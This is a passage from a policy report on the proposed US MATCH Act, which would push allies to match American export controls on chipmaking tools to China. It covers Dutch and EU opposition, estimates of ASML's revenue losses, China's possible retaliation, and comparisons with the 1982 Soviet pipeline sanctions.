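| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | – |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | – |
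| Licensing policy for covered tools | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Ban on US technology in several tools now sold |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence | Presses allies to stop servicing |
| Immersion DUV | All, by name | All, by name | Apparently all, by technical reference | Apparently all, by technical reference | Unclear |
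| Cryogenic etching | Named | Named | Not named | Not named | – |
| Chipmakers covered by identity | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | – |
| Expiry | 5 years | None | 5 years | 5 years | – |

The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill on 9 December, and the House could vote on it the same week. According to Techkoll, Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new export controls within days. Techkoll also reported a concern that linking the defence bill to a temporary budget decision at the end of the year could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

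Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to President Trump. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the defence bill fails before then, or if leaders remove the MATCH Act from it, H.R. 8170 and S. 4281 will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

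## The dispute over the MATCH Act among allied governments, toolmakers and China

The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act since the spring, mainly because the United States would claim power over Dutch exports. As Congress prepared to vote on the defence bill, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a trip to the Gulf to spend two days in Washington lobbying against the act. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

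### The Dutch and European position

Sjoerdsma answered the Dutch parliament's questions about the bill in writing on 12 May 2026, in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026). He said that every country was responsible for its own export laws, and that the government had raised its objections with Congress and the Trump administration. He wrote that the Netherlands shared its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but preferred a "surgical" approach based on specific security risks. Under EU law, he wrote, Dutch export controls are not bans and apply to all countries alike, and officials judge each licence application on its merits.

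In June Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. He warned against "cooperation by force", according to Reuters' *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. On the same trip he signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The Dutch government hoped that joining would show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further limits on ASML were unnecessary.

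This did not stop the bill, and the Dutch government's language became sharper. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026).

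The Dutch government could avoid American jurisdiction by adopting matching controls, but this would not settle the dispute. Under those controls, Dutch officials would refuse nearly every Chinese application, so they could hardly claim to judge each one on its merits. Reuters reported that the Dutch and American governments also disagree over whether ASML should sell and service some of its less advanced machines in China.

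The European Commission has taken the Dutch side. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree export restrictions through consultation instead of imposing them unilaterally, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). However, the Commission cannot negotiate a settlement alone, because member states decide export licences. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 15 June that European law offers several ways to soften the effects of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but would not say whether the government might use them.

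### Japan and South Korea

Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have published an official position on the bill by early December 2026. The Dutch government said it had discussed the bill with other countries that make chipmaking technology but kept the talks confidential, so Japan and South Korea may have objected in private.

The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Screen and Advantest all sell equipment to Chinese fabs, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*. Tokyo Electron relied on China for a larger share of its revenue in 2024 than ASML did. South Korea also makes chipmaking tools, so the United States could extend its controls to South Korean exports if Seoul did not match them.

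The South Korean government may be reluctant to criticise the bill in public because Samsung and SK Hynix need US approval every year to equip their memory plants in China.

### The case for a deadline

The bill's sponsors argue that diplomacy has had enough time to work. American officials have been asking the Dutch and Japanese governments for tighter controls since the Biden administration, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk says Congress now thinks the allies have had long enough to follow the US. This view has support in both parties, and Baumgartner's office listed five original co-sponsors from each.

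In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 20 April, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, urged the administration to curb ASML's sales to China. He said the company planned to begin shipping some deep ultraviolet machines there as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

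Supporters also argue that the current controls are unfair to American toolmakers. The United States restricted its own companies on the assumption that allies would follow, and foreign rivals have since earned money from sales and servicing that US law forbids American companies to provide. The argument is strong where Tokyo Electron competes with American companies, but weak for lithography, because American companies would not gain any business if ASML's sales stopped.

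Diplomacy produced the 2023 controls and the Dutch licence requirement for the 1980i in 2024, but not a ban on servicing or a general refusal of Chinese orders. The US government may be partly to blame for the lack of recent progress. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, limited its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. A deadline would require officials to agree with several governments on long lists of tools and parts within months, and BIS has fewer people left who know how to negotiate such agreements.

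In November Sjoerdsma said talks with the United States were going well. If the threat of legislation produced that progress, it supports the sponsors' belief that pressure works. But the progress also suggests that an agreement was possible without the law. The two governments have not published what they discussed, so outsiders cannot tell which interpretation is right.

### What ASML could lose

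Estimates of ASML's potential losses vary because they measure different things. CSIS puts China's share of the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion at 27 per cent, or about €8.8 billion. The Next Web gives 33 per cent, which may be China's share of machine sales, excluding servicing. ASML expected China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026 even without the MATCH Act.

In October IO+ estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. That is about €8.3 billion at the exchange rate the Associated Press used for ASML's 2025 revenue, or nearly all of the company's sales to China that year. The estimate is best read as a maximum, because the House texts leave out existing foreign-owned fabs, and ASML could keep selling some simpler machines to unlisted fabs that make older chips.

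The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill threatened €5–7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales. Morningstar said demand from other customers was strong enough for ASML to redirect most of the machines to them, ABC News reported. The bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent in early December because it expected Chinese sales of less advanced machines to end if the bill became law.

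ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). His figures probably include lost machine sales as well. Based on 2025 revenue, the loss would be at least €4.6 billion a year, more than three times the highest of the usual estimates of ASML's service revenue in China.

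| Estimate | Amount | Share of ASML's 2025 revenue | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO+, October 2026 | Up to $9 billion (€8.3 billion) | 25% | Nearly all Chinese business |
| Morningstar | €5–7 billion | 15–21% | Chinese sales at risk before ASML finds other buyers |
| Dassen | €4.6–4.9 billion | 14–15% | Probably machine sales and servicing |
| JP Morgan | 10% of forecast 2028 revenue | – | Reduction in expected total revenue |

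Morningstar's point about other buyers matters for the years just after a ban. Losing China would cost ASML little in machine sales while it has more orders than it can fill, but would leave it with unsold capacity in a weaker market. Servicing income is harder to replace at any time, because ASML cannot move machines that Chinese fabs own to another country.

Dassen also argued in October that restricting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. ASML has a commercial interest in making that argument. It fits the recent growth of Chinese etching companies better than it fits lithography.

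### The American toolmakers' mixed interests

There is little public evidence of what Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA or the equipment makers' trade body, SEMI, have asked Congress to do about the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a different trade body, opposed a provision of the companion Chip Security Act that would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, but that provision does not concern chipmaking tools.

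The bill could both help and hurt the American companies. Matching rules would stop Tokyo Electron from taking orders they have to refuse, but broader countrywide controls could reduce their sales to unlisted Chinese fabs, which they can still supply. China provided 43 per cent of Lam's revenue, or $2.28 billion, in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, and Lam expected that share to fall below 30 per cent. The Next Web reported in April that Applied Materials expected to lose $600–710 million of Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year.

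The clause the House committee added against unilateral controls would suit these companies, but that doesn't show they asked for it. Their best outcome would probably be a bill that restricts foreign competitors as tightly as it restricts them and covers few of the tools they still sell.

### Doubts about Washington's own policy

Allied governments would give up sales of chipmaking tools in order to slow China's production of AI chips, while the United States has allowed more such chips to be sold there. In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from AMD, and began judging applications case by case. IO+ reports that two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, argue that this inconsistency could erode European trust in American technology policy.

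The two policies are compatible in theory. A government might allow some chip sales but refuse all sales of advanced tools, because a tool keeps producing chips for years. But the Dutch and Japanese governments would bear much of the cost of that policy, while Nvidia earned money from the permitted chip sales.

Washington has also relaxed its controls for other reasons. It suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade deal with China, and BIS held back Entity List decisions for fear of raising tensions. In 2025 the White House backed an Nvidia-led lobbying campaign to strip the Gain AI Act, an AI chip measure, from that year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). An ally that ended its tool sales at Washington's request could reasonably worry that Washington would later change its mind.

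A law would partly address this worry, because it would require BIS to keep its own controls on tools. The defence bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The ban would not cover the H200, which belongs to an older generation, so it would reduce the inconsistency but not remove it.

Support for both measures grew after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and prosecutors allege that an associate of Megaspeed conspired to divert Nvidia chips to China. Although the scandal concerned chips rather than tools, it increased support for the whole package. The timing was bad for Sjoerdsma, who had reported progress in his talks only weeks earlier.

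Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and said lawmakers might have to postpone it until 2027 to amend it. His remarks appeared just before House Republicans released the negotiated text, which included a softened version of the act.

### China's warnings and possible retaliation

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 25 April, three days after the House committee approved the bill. It said the bill and related measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order" (MOFCOM). The ministry promised to take necessary measures to protect Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China opposes US MATCH Act, warns of global trade disruption, countermeasures* (2026).

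The Chinese foreign ministry repeated the criticism in May, just as President Trump arrived in Beijing for talks with Xi Jinping, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. In July, when senators planned to add the bill to the defence bill, China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. None of these statements named a specific countermeasure, but China has several ready:

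| Measure | What China has done | How it could use the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain security rules, Order No. 834 | Issued them in April 2026, with more than 15 agencies involved | Take legal action against companies it accuses of harming Chinese supply chains |
| Decree against foreign extraterritorial laws | Announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws | Penalise a toolmaker that obeys a US order |
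| Rare-earth licences | Restricted seven medium and heavy rare earths in April 2025, then partly suspended the restrictions that November | Delay or refuse shipments to foreign manufacturers |
| Controls on gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended a near-total ban on sales to the US in November 2025 and a year later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but still requires licences | Restore the ban |
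| Import duties and export control lists | Used both against Japanese companies in 2026 | Make trade more expensive for a particular ally |

Japan has already faced this kind of pressure. In June China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 20 more on a watch list, citing national security, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026). From 8 September it made importers pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical. China accused the exporters of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, and the Japanese government protested, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026).

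China did not link either action to the MATCH Act. Both let it put pressure on Japan without cutting off trade entirely, though the deposits also raise costs for Chinese companies that need the chemical.

The Dutch government had a similar experience with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. CSIS says American pressure connected with the affiliates rule contributed to the Dutch decision to take control of the company in 2025. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down the Japanese carmaker Honda's plants in Mexico. Allies therefore cannot assume that retaliation will fall mainly on the United States.

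If BIS ordered ASML to stop servicing SMIC's machines, the company could face American penalties for continuing and, under China's decree against extraterritorial laws, Chinese penalties for stopping. Sjoerdsma noted that China's countermeasures could also apply outside China.

A Dutch ban might protect ASML better than an American one, because the company would be obeying its own country's export law. That would give the Dutch government a practical reason to match the US controls, despite its objections. But a Dutch ban would also make the Netherlands a more obvious target, and the supply-chain rules are broad enough for China to act against ASML anyway.

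China has good reason to treat ASML carefully, since Chinese fabs need the company's machines, parts and engineers. A complete ban would remove much of that reason. The softened bill might leave ASML with enough Chinese business to discourage the harshest retaliation, depending on which machines and services the bill still allows.

### The Soviet pipeline sanctions of 1982

Critics of the bill can point to an earlier attempt to control allied companies. In 1982 the Reagan administration, responding to events in Poland, ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. It had barely consulted its allies. According to ChinaTalk, West European governments were sympathetic over Poland but outraged by the American claim to authority, and told the companies in their countries to resume work. The administration withdrew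 the sanctions a few months later.

The Dutch government objects today on much the same grounds. It largely shares the American security concern but denies that the United States has the right to decide what a company in the Netherlands sells. ASML could also face conflicting government orders, as the pipeline companies did.

The 1982 order, however, came suddenly, while the MATCH Act follows years of talks and would give allies at least several more months. West European leaders also wanted the pipeline because it would reduce their dependence on oil-exporting countries. ChinaTalk argues that sales to China matter to particular companies and not to allied security, but Jetten described the issue as Europe's right to decide its own economic future. Still, ASML might find other buyers for most of its machines, whereas a country cannot easily replace a major source of energy.

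ChinaTalk also argues that the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American jurisdiction over chip tools, because they let the United States use the foreign direct product rule against smuggling in other countries. This overstates what they have accepted, because a government may welcome help against smugglers without agreeing that Washington can stop legal exports from that government's territory. The Dutch government has explicitly rejected that claim.

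The dispute over the NXT:1980i is better evidence of how the Netherlands would behave. When the United States began requiring licences for some sales of that machine in 2023, the Dutch government did not tell ASML to ignore the rule, but regained its authority the next year by adopting a broader licence requirement of its own.

Sjoerdsma says that Dutch companies "decide for themselves" where to export, which is hard to reconcile with ordering ASML to defy Washington and serve Chinese customers. If the decision were left to ASML, it would probably obey the United States, because it needs American components such as Cymer's lasers. ChinaTalk says a company that broke the rules could lose access to American technology, be fined and even have assets seized.

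A repeat of 1982 therefore looks unlikely, but resentful allies could still do only the minimum the law required. That could weaken a servicing ban, which would depend on allied officials and companies to track parts and report suspicious buyers. Allied toolmakers could also try to replace American components. ChinaTalk thinks the bill would add little to the allies' grievances after disputes over Greenland and NATO. CSIS thinks those disputes and American tariffs would make it harder for Dutch and Japanese politicians to agree to new restrictions.

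Reversing course would also be harder than in 1982, when Reagan could withdraw his own order, because repealing the MATCH Act would require Congress. But the administration could avoid a confrontation without admitting that the threat had failed by using the bill's waiver, accepting weak evidence that an ally had matched US controls, or enforcing the rules loosely.

### Whether the law would help American negotiators

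A law could strengthen the United States' position with China by removing tool controls from the negotiations. If Chinese officials asked for access to immersion machines, American negotiators could answer that only Congress could grant it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has praised another China measure, the COINS Act, for this reason, saying he was "happy to refer things to the Hill".

ChinaTalk gives two historical examples. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to countries without market economies, including the Soviet Union, while the US president was trying to improve relations with Moscow. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 ensured continued arms sales to Taiwan after President Jimmy Carter withdrew diplomatic recognition, so that his administration could not bargain the sales away.

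The Taiwan example supports the argument better than the Jackson-Vanik amendment does. ChinaTalk says the amendment caused little backlash because it came from Congress. But in January 1975 the Soviet Union refused to put its 1972 trade agreement with the United States into effect, citing the new American trade law that contained the amendment. A foreign government can retaliate against a law even if it knows that the president opposed it.

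CSIS raises the objection that a mandate would limit the administration's room to negotiate. For example, American negotiators traded the affiliates rule for a pause in China's new rare-earth controls. If Congress had written the rule into law, they would have needed something else to offer. But the trade also reopened a serious gap in the Entity List.

The choice depends on whether tool controls are more useful as a lasting restriction or as something to trade. Supporters who think China's access to advanced tools is a grave threat should not want a president to be able to trade that access away. Those who think the controls achieve little, or that China will soon make its own tools, have more reason to lift them in exchange for rare earths while China still wants foreign machines.

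A law would make the American threat more believable to the Dutch and Japanese governments, because they could no longer hope that the White House would quietly drop it. But it would leave American diplomats with less to offer. Under the House texts, they could not offer to let an ally keep servicing advanced fabs without a licence in exchange for, say, stricter controls on parts. The Senate version would give them more freedom, because US controls would follow only after officials certified that diplomacy had failed.

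Putting the act in the defence bill also makes it easier for Trump to tell Xi that Congress left him no choice, since he could reject the act only by vetoing the whole bill. It is unclear whether Xi would accept this. ChinaTalk suggests that China's response might depend on whether Trump signed the act willingly, but that China might also restrict rare earths regardless of who was responsible.
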